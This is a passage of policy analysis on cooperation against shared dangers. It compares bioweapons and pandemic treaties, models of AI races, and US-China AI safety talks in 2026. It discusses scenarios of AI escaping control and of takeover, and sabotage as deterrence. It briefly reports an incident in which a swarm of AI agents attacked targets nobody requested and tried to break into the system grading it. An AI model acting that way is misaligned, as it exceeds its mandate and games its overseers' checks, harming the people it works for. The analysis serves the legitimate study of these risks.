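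The superpowers were negotiating a ban on biological weapons while their doctors worked together. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, forbids states to develop or stockpile germs as weapons, but it has no inspectors. Within about two years of signing, the Soviet Union had set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that worked on weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. In 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible.

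The convention's terms were the same for everyone, and no government refused them over how the gains would be divided. The convention failed because cheating was easy. With the chance of detection close to zero, Coe and Vaynman's condition holds only for a government that sees no point in cheating. The United States, which had a large nuclear arsenal, had concluded in 1969 that it did not need germ weapons. The Soviet Union also had a large nuclear arsenal but concluded that it did need them, partly because some Soviet officials believed the Americans were cheating.

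Inspection would have been difficult, since a vaccine factory and a weapons plant use much the same equipment. Governments spent years drafting rules for it. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats but might expose commercial secrets and biodefence work. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off predicts almost exactly this outcome, and relative gains matter only because of what inspectors might learn.

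### Samples for vaccines

The newest treaty against a shared danger has been held up over how to divide its benefits. The World Health Assembly, in which WHO members vote, adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, according to the WHO. The United States had announced that it was leaving the organisation and took no part. The agreement cannot take effect until governments finish an annex on *pathogen access and benefit-sharing*, which would set out how countries share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous germs and what they get in return from companies that use them. The agreement itself calls for participating manufacturers to set aside for the WHO a fifth of the vaccines, drugs and tests they make in a pandemic, and to donate at least half of that.

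Disputes over who gains and who loses from sharing information about diseases are older than the treaty. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the WHO after learning that an Australian company had used one to develop a vaccine that Indonesians probably could not afford. In November 2021 South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and within days other countries had banned flights from southern Africa.

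Negotiators missed their first deadline, the assembly of May 2026. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, describes the positions at the opening of the ninth formal round on 2 November. Algeria, speaking for the African countries and some of their neighbours, insisted that access and benefits be treated equally. The African group wants samples and data to stay with the countries or regions that collect them. A manufacturer would have to accept terms for using the data and sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO before it received anything. Others reply that companies may obtain genetic sequences anyway. Pakistan answered that a sequence found elsewhere is a poor substitute for timely and traceable access, and that countries will share quickly when they can see what they will get in return. Indonesia's delegate said no country wanted to depend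 on charity in the next pandemic.

Much of the detail is legal. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) lists the disputes of the September round, which included which germs count as having pandemic potential, whether to leave out influenza, and which laboratories and sequence databases may take part. Ramakrishnan was writing for the Third World Network, a campaign group that favours strong benefit-sharing. Some delegations told the group there was no reason to rush.

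This looks like a dispute over how to divide the benefits. A poor country that refuses to sign doesn't fear that Germany will use its vaccine profits to attack it. It would gain nothing from a smaller German share unless it also received more doses, so its refusal doesn't meet the test for relative gains. It can bargain for more doses only until it hands over the pathogen sample.

Fearon's argument about patience can explain why even a frightening danger doesn't speed up the talks. In the earlier example of two drafts, a state lost 5 for each year it held out, for a prize worth 10 today. If an annex pays off only when a pandemic comes, which has a small chance p each year, these amounts become 5p and 10p, and holding out for up to about two years is worthwhile whatever p is. If an outbreak made a pandemic this year ten times as likely as usual, holding out would no longer be worthwhile, because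 the state would lose 50p by waiting a year for a prize still worth about 10p.

Rich countries can get samples in other ways, which weakens the poorer countries' bargaining position. The United States, which has left the WHO, has sought promises of pathogen samples in bilateral health deals with African governments. Each government that agrees makes the others' samples a little less valuable, as Snidal's argument about third states would suggest.

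In Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026), one of the agreement's negotiators warned against losing momentum. The November round went better. Tovar da Silva Nunes, the Brazilian ambassador who co-chairs the talks, said at its close that negotiators had made considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026), but they still had no agreed text. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that governments now aim to finish in time for the May 2027 assembly. Sixty of them must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

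### The cases compared

Of the five cases, only the ban on biological weapons required rivals to give up a source of military power, as the nuclear treaties did, and it is the one that a great power secretly broke. The climate and pandemic talks stalled over money, industry and doses, which governments would fight over even if they ignored each other's rank. But the cases differ in several ways, so it is hard to attribute the outcomes to any one column of the table. The ozone treaty, for example, cost little and also posed no military risk.

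| Case | Size and certainty of the threat | Military value of what states share or give up | Key states | Division of the gains | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | Very large but gradual, and Washington now denies it | Low, though clean industry brings economic power | China, the United States, the EU, India | Kyoto exempted poorer countries, Paris lets each set its own target | World emissions from fossil fuels reached a record in 2025 |
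| Ozone | Large, and scientists were sure of the cause by 1988 | Almost none | The United States, the European Community, Japan, the Soviet Union, later China and India | Delays and a fund for poorer countries | Phase-out almost complete |
| Smallpox | Large and certain | Low for the vaccine, high for the virus | The two superpowers and about 30 countries with the disease | Everyone could stop vaccinating | Eradicated |
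| Biological weapons | Possibly very large, uncertain | High | The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain | The same ban for all | In force since 1975, but the Soviet Union broke it |
| Pandemics | Very large, with unknown timing | Low for most samples | Countries that make vaccines and countries where new diseases appear | Still in dispute | Adopted in 2025, not yet in force |

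## Would a lead in AI make relative gains matter more?

Advanced AI could endanger everyone, as a new virus can, and could strengthen whoever builds it, as the atomic bomb did. Unlike either of those, AI can help build better AI, so a small lead might grow by itself.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the strongest version of this view the dominance doctrine. In this scenario, AI systems take over most AI research, and progress speeds up because it no longer depends on human researchers. The leading country's systems improve faster than its rivals' systems, so the gap keeps widening. The leader then gains a decisive advantage by using AI to design new weapons, such as cyberattacks that disable a rival's means of retaliation, and can force everyone else to stop their own AI projects. The first step has begun, since AI companies increasingly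 use their models to build the next ones, but the later steps are predictions.

A lead can become more dangerous without getting longer. Suppose Chinese labs follow the same path as American ones, six months behind. If automated research made progress ten times as fast, the Chinese labs would get the same boost half a year later. By then they would be behind by what used to be five years of progress, and a war might already be over.

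By Powell's reasoning, leads matter little as long as nuclear retaliation would make war ruinous. An AI that could find every submarine or intercept every missile would remove that protection. The leading state would then have a larger advantage and could use it with less harm to itself.

### Anthropic's two scenarios

In May 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, published *2028*, a full statement of the case for staying ahead. The argument starts from *compute*, the advanced chips needed to train and run AI models. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main chip designer, will produce 4% as much computing power as the American firm Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Labs with more chips can run more experiments and so find better algorithms, and their better models then help to build the next ones. Anthropic argues that this turns an advantage in compute into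 "a durable lead in AI itself".

According to Anthropic, Chinese labs have stayed close to American labs by smuggling chips, renting chips in other countries and *distilling* American models (training their own models on the American models' outputs). Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028, depending on whether Washington stops these practices.

| | Washington acts | Washington does not act |
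|---|---|---|
| American lead | 12 to 24 months, and growing | A few months |
| When China matches a new American model of 2028 | 2029 or 2030 | Within months |
| Cyber power | The United States secures its networks and deters attacks | China's military gets into critical systems in most countries |
| World market | Runs mostly on American AI | Cheap Chinese AI has a large and growing share |

American AI is excellent in both scenarios. They differ mainly in how far behind China is, so a government that ignored its rival's payoff would have much less reason to prefer one to the other. But Anthropic doesn't hold the full dominance doctrine, since it expects a continuing contest and rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has won.

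Anthropic also has a commercial interest in this argument. It competes with Chinese labs that sell cheaper models, and it recommends tighter chip controls, action against distillation and government help in exporting American AI. All three would hurt its competitors or help its own sales. That is a reason to check the steps that outsiders can't easily observe, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

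Anthropic supports talks with China on AI safety and thinks they will go best when the United States has a large lead. A large lead would give Washington more to bargain with, but it would also give Beijing more reason to doubt that Washington would keep a deal it no longer needed. In 1946, the American monopoly on nuclear weapons did not make Stalin more willing to accept controls on them.

Anthropic's argument about safety is stronger. If the two countries are nearly level in AI, companies will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

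### A model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) relates the size of a lead to safety in an early and very simple model. Several teams, which could be companies or countries, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, in the simplest case a random number between 0 and 1, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

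A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 1 − e if another team's does, where e stands for enmity. Everyone gets 0 in a disaster. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose A's capability is 0.8, B's is 0.5, each knows the other's capability, and e is 1. If A took full precautions, its score would be −0.2, and B could win with any safety level below 0.7. So A cuts its precautions, B cuts its own in reply, and this goes on until A's safety level is 0.3. A's score is then 0.5, which B can't beat even with no precautions. A wins, and the chance of disaster is 70%.

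If e is 0.5, A can set its safety level at 0.6 and still win. B could beat A by dropping its own level to just under 0.3, but its AI would then work slightly less than 30% of the time, so winning would be worth slightly less than 0.3 to B. Letting A win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, to B, so B has no reason to drop that low. In general, the leader can set its safety level at the gap divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, and still win.

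| Gap between the top two teams | Chance of disaster, e = 0.5 | Chance of disaster, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 40% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because the best two are likely to be closer together. With two teams the average gap is a third, and with five it is a sixth. Averaged over all the possible capabilities, the chance of disaster is:

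| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| e = 0.5 | 42% | 67% |
| e = 1 | 67% | 83% |

Snidal found that extra rivals weaken the concern with relative gains, but in AI they increase the danger, because any one of them might cut corners.

Enmity is closely related to the relative-gains weight, r, although Armstrong and colleagues do not make the connection. Suppose each team would get half as much benefit from its rival's working AI as from its own. With relative gains weighted by r, a team values its own success at 1 − 0.5r and its rival's at 0.5 − r. The second value divided by the first is 1 − e, so e is 0.5 when r is 0, and 1 when r is 0.5. In a race between two teams, raising r from 0 to 0.5 therefore raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 67%, even though nobody has turned down an agreement.

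These percentages are useful for comparing cases, not as forecasts. They depend heavily on how much a team gains by skipping precautions. If capabilities ranged from 0 to 4, skipping precautions would make less difference, and the risk with two teams and an e of 1 would fall from 67% to 23%.

The model supports Anthropic's claim that a larger lead is safer, but only if the leader uses its lead to take precautions and its rivals neither steal its work nor attack it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, is not convinced that a large American lead would be safer. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his ChinAI newsletter, he points to a version of the model in which each team knows only its own capability, and adding teams reduces the risk if capability matters enough.

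Later models also complicate the result. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed*, two states learn more about a risky technology over time, and each can use it now or wait until it is safer. A state that is far behind or not very hostile waits, but a hostile state that is only a little behind is willing to use the technology before it is safer, so the shared risk falls if that state catches up. By this reasoning, a lead of a few months over a bitter rival could be more dangerous than no lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly increases the chance of winning, as in the race the dominance doctrine describes.

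### Why a race may defeat itself

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to develop AI as capable as people. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume, as such proposals do, that the first country to build *superintelligence*, AI far better than people at almost all mental work, will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put survival first. They argue that anyone who believes both should not want a race.

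If the assumptions are true, a rival will see the project as a threat to its existence and may attack it before it succeeds. Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid that, and none helps the case for racing:

- The rival may not have noticed what superintelligence could do. But then it isn't racing, and there is nobody to beat.
- The leader may keep the project secret. But it is hard to hide a project that needs so many chips, so much electricity and so many researchers.
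- The rival may think it can win. But then the race is close, and there is no spare time for safety.

Spying creates a similar problem, because the leader keeps its lead only if spies can't steal its work, and in that case the rival has more reason to attack.

A system that could defeat the armies of great powers would also be extremely dangerous to its own builders if it stopped obeying them. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely that is, but they argue that the advantage would be decisive only if the system improved very quickly, which would leave the least time to develop controls. Even an obedient system would give the few people in charge of it enough power to overthrow their own government.

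They therefore model the choice as an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A lone racer gets 2, and the state it leaves behind gets 0. A state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 11% likely to do the same. If the weight r is 0.5, this threshold rises to 33%, and once r is above 0.8 a state would race even if it were certain its rival would hold back.

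A government that believed it could control its system might value winning alone at more than 10, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States thinks its system has a 10% chance of escaping control, and that China has a 20% chance of building a system of its own if the United States holds back. Racing makes sense in this example because Katzke and Futerman count Chinese dominance as no better than losing control.

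Their example depends on that judgement. Suppose a Chinese system would also have a 10% chance of escaping control. Holding back would then bring a 2% chance of losing control and an 18% chance of Chinese dominance. If losing control counts as a harm of 100, racing is better only if Chinese dominance counts as more than about 44, which is the two-risks condition again. The 20% may also change, and if American restraint brought it below 10%, the United States would do better to hold back even by Katzke and Futerman's stricter count. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

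### Attack and sabotage

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reach much the same conclusion with a different argument. They argue that a state that races may lose the race, provoke a war, or lose control of the AI it builds. They add that AI is harder to count than missiles, so two governments may judge the balance of power differently and both go to war expecting to win.

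It is uncertain whether a lead in AI would provoke a preventive attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over data centres that look harmless. But if the rival's systems were clearly improving themselves, the calculation might change. Suppose a state sees a 50% chance that its rival's project will end in domination, and counts domination as a loss of 50 and nuclear war as a loss of 100. It expects to lose 25 by waiting. If an attack was sure to stop the project, the state would do better to attack as long as the chance of nuclear war was below 25%, so its fear of a rival's gain would put everyone in danger.

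Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a lead reduces these risks. A country well ahead could spend part of its lead on safety, as the leader does in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, and then offer its rivals a deal from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes both that China would let the United States get that far ahead and that Washington would use its lead for safety, in which they thought the Trump administration had shown little interest.

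*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of attack could prevent a race. It calls this idea *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, through anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They would have reason to do so whether they expected the project to succeed or to escape control. No state would then gain a lead large enough to exploit, so small gaps between states would matter less.

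Hendrycks and colleagues also worry about how much risk leaders would accept without such a threat. In the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. They fear that officials who thought they were losing an AI race might accept a more than 10% chance of losing control of AI.

Deterrence by sabotage also has weaknesses. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think it would slow AI development but not stop it permanently. If companies made their systems very hard to hack or sabotage, the only remaining threat would be missiles, and the situation would become much less stable. Better security against theft, which a leader needs to keep its lead, would therefore weaken the form of deterrence least likely to start a war.

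### How large the lead is

The same gap in AI could be too small to matter or large enough to start a war, depending on how fast AI is improving. Estimates of the gap between the US and China also disagree. Many compare *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run and many of which are Chinese, with the *closed* models that American companies keep on their own servers. The research group Epoch AI tracks that gap, and *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of 17 benchmarks, measured it separately on tests with public questions and tests with private ones. ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports figures from Bloomberg Intelligence, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned newspaper China Daily, gives a more recent figure.

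| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| ChinaTechNews | Chinese and American models, June 2026 | 6%, down from 9% in May |
| China Daily | Chinese and American models, October 2026 | About 3% |

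The private tests may be the better guide, because developers can't train a model on questions they haven't seen. The percentage gaps are harder to interpret, because they may shrink simply as both countries' models near the top of a test, and nobody can convert a 3% gap into months.

The gap may also be about to grow. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, China's immature chip industry and a crackdown on distillation. If a lead in AI makes it easier to extend that lead, the gap in months should widen as AI does more of the research. The 2026 figures don't clearly show this.

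The size of the lead also limits how far a company or country can slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones. That would allow a pause of between four and ten months, based on the figures for open models.

### Would a lead last, and is China after one?

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, a reply to Amodei, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he asks what a lead in AI would consist of. One country might have the best model while the other has more AI in its factories, vehicles and hospitals. To build drones, a country also needs minerals, energy, engineers and factories, which a model's higher test score doesn't provide. Bauschard would worry about a specific gap, such as cyberattacks that American defences could not detect. He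 also thinks a huge American lead could give Beijing a reason to act before it was too late.

Anthropic's best example is a gap of that kind. In April it gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find weaknesses in software and combine them into attacks. With its help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. A state that had such a model first could have used it to break into systems that others had not yet repaired. A lead in software can turn into power within weeks, much faster than a lead in drones or submarines.

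Ding objects to Anthropic's claim that armies can deploy new AI capabilities within weeks. He has studied more than ten technologies that spread across whole economies and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armies, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He also doubts that China would adopt AI faster than the United States, because Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. One of his readers replied that he had not taken seriously the chance that AI will improve itself very quickly. This is the main disagreement, because electricity did not speed up its own improvement.

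Even a superintelligent system might not be able to disarm a nuclear power. According to Rendall and colleagues, James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to find submarines or stop missiles. If he is right, war would stay ruinous however large the lead, and by Powell's reasoning, leads in AI would matter much less. Rendall and colleagues reply that fear of a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis, even if the fear was mistaken.

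It isn't clear that China is racing. Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI and global risk, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They don't see the secrecy or technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and note that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. But Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba among the companies that say they want to build AI at least as capable as people, and Anthropic points out that Chinese military strategists hope AI will help them overtake the United States. Both are weak evidence of a race, since a company's ambition may not reflect its government's plans and armies everywhere want AI.

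The number of competitors may matter as much as their governments' intentions. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American companies and dozens of strong Chinese ones. If each company cuts corners to beat the others, a race between two countries could carry the risks of a race among many teams.

Neorealists would put little weight on China's present intentions, because they can change. China could also overtake a paused United States without racing. Chinese labs four months behind would catch up in four months at their current pace. But if Anthropic is right that they stay close by copying American models, an American pause would slow them too, and the United States could pause for longer than the size of its lead suggests.

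## What has kept the United States and China from closer cooperation on AI safety?

Nobody knows yet whether a lead in AI would let one state dominate another, but since 2022 the American government has tried to make its lead as large as it can. In a speech that September, Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in important technologies, but that in fields such as advanced chips "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". Taken literally, this policy aims to maximize the gap itself, as a state with a relative-gains weight, r, of 1 would.

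Three weeks later the Commerce Department barred American firms from selling China the best AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips for its Chinese customers, and in October 2023 the department banned those too. In December 2024 it extended the restrictions to the fast memory that AI chips depend on. Officials said the same chips could help to design weapons and plan operations, and that Washington could not tell which Chinese buyers would pass the chips on to the army.

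### The talks from Geneva to Washington

Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese protested against American restrictions on their industry. Neither side announced a result, and no second round followed while Biden was in office.

In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already taken that position, so Washington gave up nothing, and Beijing did not have to show anyone how its nuclear command works. Such an agreement does not change the balance between the two sides, so even a government that cares a great deal about relative gains can accept it.

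After returning to office in January 2025, Donald Trump revoked Biden's order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. At a summit in Paris in February, Vice President JD Vance told other governments that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States refused to sign the summit's non-binding statement, which China signed. In July the administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. The plan called for faster building of data centres, exports of American AI, stricter enforcement of the chip controls and efforts to counter Chinese influence in international bodies, though it also called for testing advanced models for national security risks. Three days later the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI.

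Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, and the two governments agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials defended the decision in July, arguing that talks would show Washington China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Beijing a reason to reveal as little as possible.

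On 20 September the teams of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also negotiate on trade, met in New York and discussed a communication channel for AI, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a meeting in November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though some analysts thought the working groups could stop problems from escalating.

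The two governments have sometimes described their agreements differently. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" for AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Chinese ministries have continued to say "artificial intelligence". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) calls the November meeting the "next round", apparently because Beijing counts the New York talks as the first. On 10 November, Bessent was still describing the dialogue as something the two countries were setting up, according to Shi and Liu's *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (2026).

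The November meeting may not have happened. *Beijing Daily* reported that when a reporter asked for the date on 8 October, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning referred the question to the department in charge. On 24 November the Chinese magazine *Caixin* published an article by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri with a note that the dialogue would take place that month. Neither government seems to have announced a meeting or a result by 5 December. A missed date would be weak evidence of bad faith, since the Shenzhen summit occupied many of the same officials that month.

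### A chip rule and a pledge in the same week

On Monday 16 November, as Trump set off for Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in other countries. Chinese firms had been training their models on chips rented in data centres in places like Malaysia and Thailand. Under the rule, companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil must apply for American licences to buy advanced chips. According to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so Bessent's department was restricting China's access to chips while he negotiated with China about the dangers of AI.

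Trump and Xi met for an hour on Thursday. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military actions (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

| | Chip rule, 16 November | Human involvement, 19 November |
|---|---|---|
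| What the United States gives up | Some chip sales | Little, since its military policy already requires human judgement over the use of force |
| What China gives up | A way of training models on better chips than it can buy | Perhaps little, depending on its military plans |
| Effect on the American lead | Meant to protect it | None intended |
| Who can check compliance | American officials, who have struggled to track chips | Nobody outside the armed forces concerned |
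| What the public knows of it | A legal text | Bessent's description |

When asked how the understanding fitted with the race for AI supremacy, Bessent said "there's nothing to do with competition" in a rule that humans must be involved before any major operation. He added that American labs still had to keep their lead, as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks.

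His claim is plausible for now. In Keohane's terms, the understanding may be closer to harmony than to cooperation, because no general is likely to want a machine to start a war. The understanding becomes a restraint only if waiting for a human loses battles, for example against missiles or drones that arrive faster than an officer can react. Each side would then gain by removing the human whatever the other did, and neither could see whether the other had done so. The word "major" also excludes a good deal, such as a single drone that picks its own target.

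Bessent reportedly made a different argument on CNBC in May, that talks with China were possible because the United States was ahead. By that reasoning, talks would be less likely if the United States fell behind. Nuclear history gives this some support, since the Soviet Union accepted a freeze on missile launchers only after it had caught up. But the same history suggests that a limit on AI itself would be hard to agree on. If Washington will talk only while it leads, and Beijing will not accept a limit that keeps it in second place, they may never both be willing at the same time.

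### What an alert gives away

Of the new arrangements, only the incident channel would require each government to do something it might not otherwise do. Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will China and the US discuss in their November AI dialogue?"), by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists what is missing from the channel. A Chinese official involved in the negotiations told the account that the two sides ran short of time in September and left the specifics for November. They still had to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what would happen to a government that failed to report. They also had no common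 definition of a serious risk or of a model out of control.

These details decide whether a government would use the channel at all, because an alert also reveals to the rival what the sender's systems can do and where its security failed. Suppose a system escapes from a laboratory in state A and spreads to computers in both countries. If A doesn't warn state B, the system does damage of 5 to each. If A does, B shuts down its copies and the damage falls to 1 each, but the alert reveals secrets, which is a loss of 2 for A and a gain of 2 for B. A then ends up with −3 and B with +1, compared with −5 each if A stays silent. A sends the alert only if its r is no higher than one third.

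If the damage without a warning were 20 each, A would send the alert at any r up to about 0.81. The channel should therefore work best for the worst incidents, provided the sender recognises in time how bad the incident is. Governments that fear each other have a reason to stay silent about smaller incidents, which are the ones they could learn most from. Yuyuan Tantian similarly argues for strict reporting rules because, without reports, nobody can build up a record of cases or learn how the risks develop.

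### Amodei's essay and Beijing's reply

On 12 September, two weeks before the Washington agreements, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay asking the industry to slow down. His first reason was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was now helping to build its successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked it to attack and tried to break into the system that was grading it. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

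Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees, so they could check what the company did. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. Amodei thought coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing the American lead.

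In the same essay Amodei asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", to crack down on smuggling, and to stop Chinese firms from using data centres abroad. The rule of 16 November imposed much of that last restriction. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry responded within two days. It called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", although Amodei runs a private company and doesn't speak for the US government.

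Amodei's two requests are consistent if a leader can slow down only by as much as it leads, because a longer lead then allows more time for safety. To Beijing, the same plan looks like a request to stop catching up, and the chips are only part of the reason. Suppose Chinese labs are six months behind and both countries halve their speed. The gap in capability would stay the same, but the Chinese labs would need twelve months instead of six to reach the point where American labs are today.

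The proposal could still be sincere. Anthropic accepted a burden at home when it offered to let evaluators in, and Amodei presented the American lead partly as protection against authoritarian governments, an aim anyone who shares Anthropic's view of China would have. But a Chinese official who believed everything Amodei wrote about the danger could still reject the plan, because it would reduce one risk to China and increase another.

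### Views from China

Chinese officials usually describe AI in terms of absolute gains. At the New York dinner where Bessent spoke in November, Ambassador Xie Feng said that the two countries "stand to gain from cooperation and lose from confrontation" (Sedensky, *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties*, 2026). In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told American visitors that the two countries had the ability and the duty to keep AI under human control, and he called for rules that would apply worldwide (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026).

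Beijing does not want a deal between two countries to set those rules. In September, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was asked whether the dialogue with Washington was enough for governing AI, and he said that the United Nations should be the main channel (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). On the day of the chip rule, a reporter asked about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. Mao replied that AI belongs to all humanity and that governments should not draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive groups (China News Service).

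This position may be sincere, but it also serves China's interests. A country that is behind gains from wider access to technology, and China would probably find more support in the UN than in a club organised by Washington. In 2025 China also restricted its own exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need, in response to American tariffs. That was retaliation more than an attempt to hold back a rival, but it is hard to reconcile with a general preference for open exchange.

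Outside the ministries, Chinese commentators object mostly to the combination of cooperation and containment. Xiang Ligang, who writes on telecoms and technology policy, called Amodei's proposal hostile, saying that Amodei admits slowing AI would eventually need China's cooperation while asking for restrictions that would slow China down. Xiao Qian, who studies AI governance at Tsinghua University, noted that Chinese open-source models are among Anthropic's competitors. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, argued more broadly that once people describe AI as a technology that determines national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary firm. Sears similarly feared that describing a danger in national terms can crowd out its description as a threat to everyone.

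All three were speaking to the *Global Times*, a nationalist state newspaper, so they are not a representative sample of Chinese opinion. Other Chinese researchers have worked closely with foreign colleagues on AI's dangers. In March 2024 the computer scientist Andrew Yao and other Chinese scientists signed a statement in Beijing with Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, that called for limits on AI systems copying or improving themselves without human approval. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, saw the September summit's emphasis on working-level talks and crisis management as an attempt to make stability between the two countries last. In the *Caixin* article, Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's Shenzhen campus, wanted the dialogue to turn next to what developers must do before releasing a system.

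### The chips as a test

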